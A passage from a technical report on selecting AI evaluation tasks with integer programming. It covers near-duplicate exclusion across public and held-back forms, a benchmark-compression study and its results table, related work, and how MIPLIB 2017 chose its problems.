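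Near-duplicates need a stricter rule here than in a single suite. If cyber 1 is public and cyber 2 is held back, a developer who trains on the public task also prepares the model for the secret one. The exclusion therefore has to cover both forms:

x_1,public + x_2,public + x_1,held + x_2,held ≤ 1.

The six-task bank then can't supply two forms, because one of them would have no cyber task. If the evaluator applied the exclusion only within each form and allowed a budget of 10 for each, the solver would put cyber 1, biology 2 and autonomy 1 in one form and the remaining three tasks in the other, with information of at least 1.4 on both. The two forms would look parallel, but the held-back cyber task would offer little protection.

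### Integer programming in published benchmarks

No published AI evaluation suite appears to combine an information target, domain quotas and a budget in one integer program. The closest example is Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treat two prompts as redundant if their embeddings are close. The program is:

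maximize x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N

subject to x_i + x_j ≤ 1 for every redundant pair,

with every x_i equal to 0 or 1.

Each constraint has the same form as the rule that excludes one of the two cyber tasks. The program has no information target, quota or budget, and the number of redundant pairs determines the length of the suite. The commercial solver CPLEX took 30 seconds to two minutes to find the exact optimum for 1,000 prompts. Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend a heuristic that found equally large sets in their preferred set-up.

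The method was tested with 66 language models on four benchmarks, and its subsets were compared with random subsets of the same size. The error is the average difference, in percentage points, between a model's score on the subset and its score on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Prompts kept | Rank correlation: selected | Rank correlation: random | Error: selected | Error: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
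| GPQA | 116 of 446 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| IFEval | 200 of 541 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 284 of 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 332 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Random subsets reproduced the scores better than the selected sets on all four benchmarks, and the rankings at least as well. The selected sets cover the subject categories more evenly, which partly explains their larger errors. In one version of the MMLU-Pro subset, mathematics fell from 12.5 to 6.4 percent of prompts and biology rose from 5.9 to 11.7 percent. An evaluator with category labels could get an even spread more directly with quotas.

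The definition of redundancy is also very broad. The recommended set-up counts the closest 20 percent of all pairs as redundant, so each prompt in a 1,000-prompt benchmark has about 200 supposed duplicates on average. These prompts tend to share a subject and a level of difficulty, but they aren't interchangeable. On three of the benchmarks, a model got the same result on a discarded prompt and its nearest retained neighbour 58 to 64 percent of the time, about the same rate as for other pairs matched on category and difficulty. An evaluator who wants to exclude true near-duplicates needs a much stricter limit, and should check that models tend to get the same result on both prompts in a pair.

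Other work has some of the same elements. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) represents the choice of k benchmark questions with a 0-or-1 variable for each question, as Theunissen did for human tests, but the questions are chosen to reconstruct the full score. Zheng and colleagues used quotas and a cost rule but searched by swapping tasks, and Smola used greedy rules to select whole benchmarks within a budget. Von Davier combined a full blueprint with AI-written items, but for human test-takers. Ling and colleagues' survey divides methods for shortening benchmarks into six families, none of which is integer programming.

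Outside AI evaluation, integer programming has already been used to choose the problems in a large benchmark suite, the 2017 edition of MIPLIB. Researchers use MIPLIB, a library of integer programs, to compare solvers. According to *MIPLIB 2017*, the selection reduced 5,721 problems to a collection of 1,065, with a subset of 240 for benchmarking.

MIPLIB's *Selection Methodology* describes a program that chose the collection by maximizing the number of problems while taking equally many from each cluster of similar ones. It required at least one problem from every new submission and allowed at most five from any group that came from the same underlying model, much like a cap on tasks per environment in an AI evaluation suite. Another program chose the benchmark subset, with additional constraints based on how well existing solvers had performed. The organizers then replaced two of the selected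 problems by hand after finding that they caused numerical trouble.
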